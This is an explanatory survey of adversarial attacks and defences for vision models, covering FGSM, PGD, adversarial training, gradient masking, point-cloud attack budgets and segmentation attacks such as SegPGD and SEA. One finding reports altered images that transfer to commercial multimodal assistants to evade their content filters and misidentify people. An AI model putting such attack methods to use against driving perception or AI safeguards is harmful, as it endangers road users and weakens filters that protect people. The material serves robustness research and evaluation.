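# Adversarial Robustness Beyond Image Classification: Segmentation, Detection, Tracking and 3D Vision

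## Adversarial examples and what image classification taught

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, an image classifier (a neural network that gives one label to a whole picture) recognises a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the wrong label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and most of what researchers have learned about it since comes from image classifiers. But many vision models instead label every pixel of a street scene, draw boxes around pedestrians, follow a car from frame to frame, or process 3D coordinates from a laser scanner. Experiments are needed to establish how much of the knowledge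 from classifiers applies to these models.

Suppose a classifier $f$ is given an image $x$ with correct label $y$. Under the usual definition, also used in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the distance $\|x'-x\|$ is small and $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack also requires $f(x')$ to be one particular wrong label. The budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. For images, it most often limits the change to each colour value of each pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

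The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its formula by requiring a human annotator to give $x$ and $x'$ the same label. The assumption mostly holds at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small human study that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images, so even people would not get a perfect score.

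### One gradient step, then many

Training a network relies on its loss $L$, a number that is large when the answer is wrong, and on the gradient of that loss, which shows how to adjust the network's parameters θ to make it smaller. An attacker can use the same machinery in reverse, keeping θ fixed and asking how to adjust the pixels to make the loss larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

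$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

The arithmetic of FGSM is easy to follow in a toy classifier that multiplies four pixel values between 0 and 1 by the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For a cat picture with values (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6), the sum is 0.2, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". The loss rises as the sum falls, so the signs of its gradient are (−, +, −, +), the reverse of the weights' signs. With ε = 8/255, about 0.031, one FGSM step changes the pixel values to (0.469, 0.531, 0.269, 0.631). The sum falls to about −0.05, and the classifier answers "dog".

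No pixel changed by more than 0.031, but the sum moved by 0.25 because the four small changes all shifted it in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to explain adversarial examples. If each of $n$ inputs changes by $\varepsilon$ and the weights have average size $m$, the sum can shift by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with weights of average size 0.1, changing each value by 0.031 could move the sum by almost 10.

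For the toy classifier one step is the best possible attack, since its gradient is the same everywhere. The loss of a deep network bends, and the direction that looked best at $x$ may be wrong a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes small steps and looks again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips any value outside the budget to the nearest edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 (on the 0–255 scale), so without clipping the steps alone could move a pixel by 14. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. When they restarted it 100,000 times around single images, the final losses were tightly clustered, and they conjectured that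 no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD became the standard test largely because of that conjecture, which assumes that following the gradients is an effective way to increase the loss.

### What the attacker knows

Both methods differentiate through the model, so they need full knowledge of it and are called white-box attacks. In an early case from 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet by changing each value in an image by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

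A black-box attacker, who has no access to the model's parameters, can either query the model many times to estimate from its outputs which way the loss rises, or use a transfer attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on their own model and uses it on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with two networks that classify handwritten digits, one ordinary and one trained to resist adversarial examples. Examples made on the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% in the other direction.

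The result of a transfer test depends a good deal on the source model, and examples made on an undefended model can make a defended one look almost unaffected. Mądry and colleagues attacked a defended classifier directly with 7-step PGD and reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when they made the examples on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they made them on the same network without any defence. The classifier scored 87.3% on unaltered images.

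### Training to resist, and defences that only seemed to

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice, PGD produces a new adversarial version of each training image, and the network learns from that version. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and 45.8% under 20-step PGD (robust accuracy). The attack used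 in training has to be strong, since networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets showed no resistance to PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Other defences seemed to need less computation. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut one attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that this happened because the gradients the attack needed had shrunk by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. The adversarial examples still existed, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found them in 2016 with a modified attack. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients less useful to a weak attack, and the attack's failure is mistaken for robustness.

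Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. One type of defence cleaned up the image before classifying it, using operations with no usable derivative. Since the cleaned image was nearly the same as the original, the attackers ran the cleaning step as normal but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing gradients. This reduced one such defence's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat many-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or allowing larger changes to the image does no more damage.

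An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, as in the cleaning case. Tramèr and colleagues' first example is an attack on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the *k* largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient changes abruptly and gives PGD no consistent direction to follow. An attacker who knows this can estimate the slope from the model's outputs at many nearby points instead of relying on the gradient at one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own, which makes it harder to rank defences against each other.

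AutoAttack, the working compromise, is a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks that needs no tuning. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its early standings, k-Winners-Take-All kept 18.50% robust accuracy and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04%, close to their own measurement. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, still invites outside adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high.

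Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading entries as of July 2026:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. All three leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step applied after training that suppresses small variations of a network's internal features around their mean. This can also mask gradients, so the last percentage point or two deserves some caution. Most of the CIFAR-10 figure does not depend on MeanSparse, since Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 74% by adversarial training.

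### The other tasks

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, pedestrian or sky. The network usually starts with a backbone, the part of an image classifier that extracts features, and adds layers that turn its coarse features into a full-size map. A million-pixel image therefore has a million predictions, and an attacker tries to make as many of them wrong as possible with a single alteration of the image. Performance is usually measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

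An object detector must determine how many objects an image contains and return a box, a class and a confidence for each. Most detectors propose far more boxes than there are objects, then discard low-confidence boxes and near-duplicates. An attacker has more ways to cause an error than with a classifier, and can make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class or misplace a box. Average precision (AP, or mAP when averaged over classes) scores a detector on both the share of objects it finds and the share of its boxes that are correct.

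Trackers follow objects over time, across the frames of a video. A single-object tracker receives a box around its target in the first frame and searches for it in each later one. A multi-object tracker commonly runs a detector on every frame and links the boxes into paths. In both kinds, an error can persist after its cause is gone. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Tracker Hijacking that alters only a few frames and leaves the tracker wrong long afterwards.

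3D data often comes as a point cloud, an unordered set of coordinates sampled from surfaces, for instance by LiDAR (a laser scanner). There is no pixel grid, and shuffling the list must not change the answer. PointNet, which Charles Qi and colleagues introduced in 2017, handles this in two moves. It runs the same small network $h$ on every point separately, giving each a list of features. Then, for each feature, it keeps only the largest value found at any point:

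$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) = g\Big(\max_{i}\, h(x_i)\Big)$$

and a final network $g$ classifies the result. Suppose three points have the features (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). The pooled result is (0.7, 0.9). The third point supplies neither maximum, and deleting it changes nothing, whereas deleting the first would drop the second feature from 0.9 to 0.4. A small share of the points can decide the output.

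LiDAR detectors for driving have to cover whole streets, and many first sort the points into voxels (small boxes) or pillars (vertical columns). The network computes features for each occupied cell and then processes the cells much like pixels. Pillars give a flat map seen from above, which is faster to process. Each point is assigned to exactly one cell, so the gradient doesn't show how the output would change if the point crossed into the next cell.

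### Six findings to test

Image classification left six findings that researchers have since tried on these tasks.

1. Undefended models fail at tiny budgets. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. Far larger models are still vulnerable: Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, made GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 misread subtly altered images.

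2. Many published defences fall to adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen from leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues still call visual adversarial robustness largely unsolved.

3. Adversarial training works but costs clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture, as no ordinary accuracy was on record for the exact one; with exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0.

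4. Examples transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues never saw the weights of the commercial systems. They ran plain PGD on public CLIP models, networks that match images with text, and in tests on misidentifying people and evading content filters succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six systems. Alterations that change what a model recognises transfer well, they argue, because different networks share low-level visual features. Images that smuggle in instructions transfer much less reliably.

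5. Larger models and more data help. Bartoldson and colleagues needed 300 million synthetic images for their 74%, and their fitted curves level off near 90%, with human-level robustness some 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations away. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 classifiers under visible changes such as overlaid patterns. Ten times the parameters went with a 13.4-point lower attack success rate, ten times the data with only 3.2 points. Those attacks had no budget, so the figures say little about changes of 8/255.

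6. Guarantees exist but cover small changes. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given prediction, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, can supply one even for large networks. RobustBench concentrates on defences that hold up under attack and refers readers elsewhere for methods that come with proofs.

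## Choosing the attacker's limits and the measure of failure

To measure robust accuracy, researchers must first decide what the attacker may change, by how much, and which errors count as a success. For image classifiers, the convention is that the attacker may change any pixel by up to 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet) and succeeds by causing any wrong label. Point clouds have no such convention, and for models that give many answers per image, researchers must also decide what counts as a success.

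### Pixels and patches

A per-pixel budget works the same way for segmentation and detection as for classification, since the input is still an image. Its natural unit is 1/255, one brightness step of an 8-bit image, whatever the picture shows. Some tests instead cap the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. The L2 norm grows with the size of the image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.7 for a 32-by-32 image and 28 for a 512-by-512 one, so an L2 budget chosen for one dataset is a poor guide for another with a different image size.

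In a patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels in one small region to any colours but must leave the rest of the image alone. A 50-by-50 patch covers about 1% of a 512-by-512 image. The patch is visible, so attackers who print one rely on people taking it for a sticker or a poster. A patch placed over a pedestrian may stop a detector from finding them simply by covering them, so the tester should also try a plain grey patch of the same size. In segmentation, the tester must also decide whether to include the pixels under the patch in the score, since the patch has replaced what was there.

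### Shifting, adding and dropping points

A point cloud gives the attacker more freedom because the number of points isn't fixed. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi and Bajić (2023) distinguish attacks that shift, add or drop points. Shifting points is most like attacking an image, and PGD needs little change to perturb coordinates instead of colour values. To add points, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, place new points on top of existing ones that survive PointNet's max pooling, move the new points until the label changes, and discard any that barely moved. To drop points, an attacker estimates how much each one contributes to the correct answer and deletes the largest contributors. Xiang and colleagues did not allow deletion, so that the points would still cover the object's surface, but deleting 100 or 200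 points has since become common.

Ji, Wang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, complain that most earlier studies used different datasets, budgets and measures. Their benchmark uses clouds of 1,024 points and allows an attacker to add 100 points, drop 200 or shift points by up to 0.16. This makes two shifting attacks comparable, but there is no common scale for a shift of 0.16 and 200 missing points, so a ranking across the three types of attack partly reflects the limits chosen.

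### Measuring the change

When points only shift, each has a known original position. The limit can then apply to the distance any one point moves, to the L2 norm of all the changes together, or to the number of points that move. Once points appear or disappear, this pairing breaks down, and most researchers turn to two measures that look for the nearest original point instead. For an original cloud $S$ and an altered cloud $S'$, Xiang and colleagues define the Chamfer distance $D_C$ as the average squared gap and the Hausdorff distance $D_H$ as the largest:

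$$D_C = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|_2^2 \qquad D_H = \max_{y\in S'}\,\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|_2^2$$

The table gives these measures for three alterations of a 1,024-point cloud, assuming each moved point is still nearest to its own original position.

| Measure | One point moves 0.5 | Every point moves 0.05 | 200 points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest move by any point | 0.5 | 0.05 | undefined |
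| L2 norm, whole cloud | 0.5 | 1.6 | undefined |
| Points changed | 1 | 1,024 | 200 |
| Chamfer | 0.00024 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Hausdorff | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0 |

A viewer would probably notice all three, yet each gets a low score on some measure. The single point sticks out by a quarter of the object's width, but it hardly affects the Chamfer distance, which averages it with 1,023 zeros. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds the Hausdorff distance to its attack. Limiting only the number of points moved constrains the attacker even less. One attack in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) moved a single point by 0.5 per coordinate in each of ten rounds. The average L2 norm was 2.6, compared with 0.6 for an attack that could move every point.

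Moving every point by 0.05 stays within most Hausdorff limits but can roughen the whole surface, since neither distance depends on how neighbouring points lie relative to each other. Wen and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in local curvature, which they estimate from the directions of each point's 16 nearest neighbours.

Ji and colleagues measure both distances only from the altered cloud to the original. Removing a fifth of the points therefore scores zero on both, because every remaining point is still where it was in the original. Measuring from the original cloud to the altered one as well would detect the missing points.

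Other researchers measure in both directions, but their formulas differ. Wen and colleagues add the Chamfer distances in the two directions. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) uses the larger of the two and doesn't square the gaps, and Naderi and Bajić give a version that sums over the points instead of averaging. For the cloud in which every point moves 0.05, the Chamfer distance is 0.0025 under the one-way formula, 0.05 without squaring, and about 5.1 with two-way sums.

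A different kind of limit requires points to stay on the object's surface. Liu and colleagues push each shifted point back onto the triangle of the 3D model that it came from and stop it at the triangle's edges. Only the spacing of the points changes, so a viewer may see clumps and bare patches but no spikes. This rule needs the 3D model, which a raw scan doesn't include. It also cut the attack's success rate against PointNet on 40 object classes from 90.1% to 26.0%. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) points out that an L2 limit treats movement along the surface the same as movement off it, so sliding a point 0.1 along a tabletop uses as much of the budget as lifting it 0.1 into the air.

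### What a shift of 0.05 amounts to

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, scale objects to fit between −1 and 1 and let each coordinate change by up to 0.05. At this scale, a 4.5 m car spans 2 units, so 0.05 is about 11 cm. A point that moves by 0.05 along all three axes travels 0.087, or 19 cm. With the same scaling, the 0.16 that Ji and colleagues allow would be 36 cm.

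Since the scaling makes all objects the same size, the same budget allows a larger physical change on a larger object. A budget of 0.05 is 2.5 mm on a 10 cm cup and 1 m on a 40 m airliner. LiDAR scans of streets, however, keep their coordinates in metres, so a limit of 5 cm per point is the same for a car and a pedestrian.

Two reasonable-looking limits can be far apart when both are expressed as L2 norms. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and if all of them change by 0.05, the L2 norm is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. In their early study, Liu and colleagues capped the norm of the whole change at 1 for untargeted attacks. The 0.05 rule therefore allows almost three times as much change in total. But the cap of 1 allows an attacker to move one point by a full unit (2.25 m on the car) and leave the rest alone, which the 0.05 rule forbids. Neither limit is stricter in every respect,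 so success rates under the two can't be compared, even for the same classifier and dataset. L2 limits also vary, and in other tests Sun and colleagues set ones that work out at 4.4 to 17.7 for 1,024 points.

### Why "imperceptible" has no settled meaning

Wen and colleagues argue that small noise is hard to see in a photograph because the picture's own patterns hide it. A point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge the shape mostly from depth and outline, where a few stray points stand out. Sun and colleagues say there was no quantitative study of how much change people tolerate, so they chose a limit of 0.05 empirically and checked by eye that the objects were still recognisable.

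Wen and colleagues showed 128 online participants an original point cloud beside two adversarial versions, one from the curvature-based attack and one from Xiang and colleagues' attack. In 82% of 1,500 trials, participants judged the curvature-based version closer to the original. This result ranks the two attacks, but it doesn't show that either would go unnoticed.

Newer attacks define imperceptibility in their own ways. *PWAVEP* (2026) describes one attack that equates it with preserving the object's shape, and another, from *Hide in Thicket* (2024), that hides deformations where the surface is already complicated. *Hide in Thicket* presents its premise, that eyes are more sensitive to some parts of an object than others, as an intuition. *Topo-ADV* (2026) emphasizes keeping the points evenly spaced while the surface underneath changes. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable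 Point Cloud Attack* (2025) relaxes the imperceptibility requirement to allow small deformations that look plausible.

The standard can be even looser in LiDAR scenes. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) calls imperceptibility a basic requirement, but then reports only that objects stay recognisable at every attack level, including one where half of a car is missing. If an object is still recognisable, its original label is still correct, which is all the definition of an adversarial example requires, but the change may be easy to notice.

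### Counting the errors

Suppose an image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, and an attack makes the model label everything as road. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label, is still 90%. The overlap score is 90% for road and 0% for pedestrian, so the mean of the two, mIoU, is 45%. Pixel accuracy can stay high when a model misses small objects, but mIoU falls because it gives every class equal weight. mIoU is also harder to attack directly because it depends on totals over many images.

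For detectors, mAP can count a box as correct even if it points the wrong way. Researchers often divide the score under attack by the clean score, as *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does with its "mAP ratio". This adjusts for differences in clean performance, but it can make a poor detector look good. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean mAP of 70.5 on the driving dataset nuScenes for the detector FocalFormer3D, and 35.9 for the older PointPillars. FocalFormer3D could lose 49% of its score under attack and still match PointPillars without an attack. If PointPillars lost only 20%, its ratio would be higher, 80% to 51%, but its mAP under attack would be just 28.7.

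The attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, depends on which inputs are counted. Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues attack only point clouds that the classifier already gets right. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) defines the rate as the share of adversarial clouds that the target model misclassifies, which appears to include clouds it would have got wrong without the attack.

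With a weak attack, errors that the classifiers already make on unaltered point clouds can account for almost all of the reported success rate. On Ji and colleagues' leaderboard, Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack has an average success rate of 12.49% when run as a transfer attack. The error rate on unaltered clouds, averaged over the same classifiers and defences, is about 12.3%.

Chandorkar and colleagues object that studies of LiDAR detectors inflate attack success rates by counting objects that the detector already missed on clean data. For example, if a detector misses 400 of 1,000 objects without any attack, and an attack hides 150 of the other 600, the inflated rate is 55% and the true rate is 25%. A better detector that misses only 100 objects without an attack, and loses the same 25% of the rest under attack, gets an inflated rate of 32.5%.

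Chandorkar and colleagues leave out objects that the detector misses even without an attack, but they count a correct detection as a success for the attack if its confidence falls below 0.15. On the Waymo driving dataset, their rate differs from the standard one by at most 0.02. Either those misses inflated the standard rate only slightly there, or the two changes partly cancelled out. Leaving out these misses can also favour a weak detector, since the objects it finds are probably the easy ones.

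Success rates are least informative when the attack has no fixed budget. Many point cloud attacks search for the smallest change that works, and they nearly always find one. Sun and colleagues reduced both an undefended PointNet and a defended one to 0% accuracy this way. The defence's only benefit was to raise the mean L2 norm of the changes from 0.77 to 1.62.

### A checklist for reading a robustness figure

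1. Convert the budget into brightness steps, centimetres or a share of the points. For a point cloud this requires knowing how the researchers scaled the data.
2. Check whether the limit applies to each coordinate, each point or the whole cloud.
3. For a Chamfer or Hausdorff distance, look up the formula: one direction or both, squared or not, average or sum.
4. Find out whether the attack had a fixed budget. If it searched for the smallest change that works, compare distances rather than success rates.
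5. Put the clean score beside the score under attack, and work out both the difference and the ratio.
6. See whether the success rate includes inputs that the model got wrong without an attack, and whether false detections count.
7. Check whether the attack was white-box and adapted to the defence.

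## Testing image segmentation models

Attacks on segmentation models date from 2017 and borrowed heavily from work on classifiers. Cihang Xie and colleagues took gradient steps that counted only the pixels the model still classified correctly, with no limit on the total change. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues searched for a single pattern that would push many different images towards a chosen segmentation. In 2018, Anurag Arnab and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on the average loss over all pixels. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, describe this obvious extension of PGD as slow, often needing hundreds of steps. They also say these early attacks led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

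Undefended segmentation models are just as fragile as image classifiers. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) changed each colour value in a Cityscapes street scene by at most 0.0011, about a quarter of one brightness step. An undefended model then mislabelled 99% of the pixels.

### Why pixels that are already wrong get in the way

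An attack on a classifier has to change only one prediction, while an attack on a segmentation model may have to change the predictions for 100,000 or more pixels. PGD sums the gradients from all the pixels to choose its next step, so a pixel with a large gradient strongly influences that step even if the model already misclassifies it.

The usual loss makes this worse. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to a pixel's correct class, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, bound the size of its gradient. Let $u$ be the pixel's scores for the $K$ classes before the model turns them into probabilities. The gradient has the component $p_y - 1$ for the correct class and $p_t$ for each wrong class $t$, so its squared length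 is

$$\|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{t\neq y} p_t^2$$

The wrong classes share a total probability of $1-p_y$. Their sum of squares is smallest when they share it equally, which gives $(1-p_y)^2/(K-1)$, and it can't exceed $1-p_y$. Therefore

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

Both ends of this range rise as $p_y$ falls. For example, PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs, has 21 classes, counting 20 kinds of object and the background. With 21 classes, the squared length lies between 0.17 and 0.56 for a pixel that is still correct at $p_y = 0.6$, and between 1.03 and 1.97 for a lost pixel at $p_y = 0.01$, so the lost pixel always has the larger gradient. If the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes in the same proportions for both pixels, the lost pixel's gradient is about 2.5 times as long (0.99/0.4).

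The cross-entropy loss is just as misleading. If an attack lowers the true-class probability of an already misclassified pixel from 0.01 to 0.001, the total loss rises by 2.3 but no label changes. Lowering that probability from 0.6 to 0.3 for a correctly classified pixel adds only 0.7, though it may well change the pixel's predicted label.

### Reweighting the pixels

SegPGD, which Jindong Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes how much correctly and wrongly classified pixels count in the loss as the attack proceeds. At step $t$ of $T$, it multiplies the loss of correct pixels by $1-\lambda$ and that of wrong pixels by $\lambda$, with $\lambda = (t-1)/(2T)$. Wrong pixels therefore have no weight at the first step and almost the same weight as correct pixels by the last. They need some weight because a step that leaves them out of the loss can make them correct again.

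CosPGD, from Shashank Agnihotri and colleagues, sets a separate weight for each pixel. It maps each class score to a value between 0 and 1. The weight is the cosine similarity between these values and the ideal answer, which has 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose only two classes have values noticeably above zero. The weight is 0.95 if the correct class has 0.9 and the other has 0.3, but falls to 0.11 if the correct class has 0.1 and the other has 0.9.

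Croce and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the ideal answer. From their derivation, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$w(p_y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y \ln\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{p_y}\Big)$$

This weight shrinks to zero as $p_y$ does. It is 0.29 for the correct pixel in the example and 0.023 for the lost one, so the correct pixel's gradient is now about 5 times as large as the lost pixel's.

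Their second loss, masked cross-entropy, excludes every pixel that is already misclassified. The drawback is that pixels oscillate, leaving the loss when they become misclassified and re-entering it when they drift back to the correct label.

| Loss | Lost pixel's gradient, relative to the correct pixel's |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.5 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.8 |
| SegPGD, last step | 2.5 |
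| Jensen-Shannon | 0.19 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 |

In Croce and colleagues' tests, masking misclassified pixels out of the loss tended to work best at large perturbation budgets, and the Jensen-Shannon loss at small ones. They conjecture that a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely return, so the attack can ignore them. With a small budget, they suggest, many of these pixels stay close to the boundary, so the attack still has to give them some weight.

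### Turning mIoU into a goal for each image

All of these losses aim at pixel accuracy. To attack mIoU one image at a time, although it depends on totals over the whole test set, Croce and colleagues use an upper bound. For a class $s$, let $N_s$ be the number of pixels that truly belong to it, which no attack can change. Let $C_s$ be the number of those that the model labels correctly, and $W_s$ the number of other pixels to which it wrongly gives the class. Leaving $W_s$ out of the denominator can only raise the score:

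$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{C_s}{N_s+W_s} \;\le\; \frac{C_s}{N_s}$$

Averaging over the classes and splitting $C_s$ into the contributions $C_{s,i}$ of the individual images $i$ gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \sum_s \frac{C_{s,i}}{N_s}$$

Every correct pixel of class $s$ now adds a fixed $1/(K N_s)$ to the bound, regardless of the predictions in other images. In the earlier example of 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, a correct pedestrian pixel adds nine times as much as a correct road pixel. If the model labels every pixel as road, the bound is 50% and the true mIoU is 45%.

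The class-balanced attack uses masked cross-entropy and divides each pixel's loss by $N_s$. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training images so that the attack uses no information from the test set.

### SEA and what it found

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs the Jensen-Shannon, masked and class-balanced attacks separately on every image, for 300 steps each. All three use APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. They start with a larger budget than the attacker is allowed, because Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck at the allowed budget. The first 90 steps use twice the allowed budget, the next 90 use one and a half times, and the last 120 use the allowed budget itself. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack pulls the altered image back inside the new limit.

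To report pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the worst of the three attack results for each image. This doesn't work for mIoU, because changing the result chosen for one image alters the totals for whole classes. SEA therefore starts with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU, goes through the images in random order, and swaps in another attack's result wherever that lowers the score. It usually converges after 5 to 10 passes.

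The table gives pixel accuracy under attack on PASCAL VOC, with clean accuracy in brackets. DDC-AT is a 2021 adversarial training method that adds branches to the network. The third model started from an adversarially trained backbone.

| Model | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (93.4%) | 0.5/255 | 46.9% | 43.0% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.1% |
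| Ordinary training | 1/255 | 17.2% | 12.9% | 8.2% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| DDC-AT (92.8%) | 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Robust backbone (92.7%) | 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| Robust backbone | 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 28.1% |

The class-balanced attack matters most for mIoU. On the third model at 12/255, it reduces mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for plain masking and 26.4% for CosPGD. The figures at 0.5/255 measure a model's sensitivity more than any practical danger, since an ordinary 8-bit image can't store half a brightness step.

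SEA gets 900 steps in total and each single attack gets 300, so part of its lead comes from extra computation. The comparison between single attacks was also uneven, because Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget but ran CosPGD and SegPGD with plain PGD and a fixed step size. Matyasko and colleagues later reran the comparison with the improved procedure for every loss. On the robust-backbone model at 12/255, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 34.6% under CosPGD and from 45.3% to 35.9% under SegPGD, while it stayed at 31.5% under masked cross-entropy. Most of CosPGD's apparent weakness on this model therefore came from its optimization procedure. The choice of loss still matters, because accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy was 53.1% even with the improved procedure.

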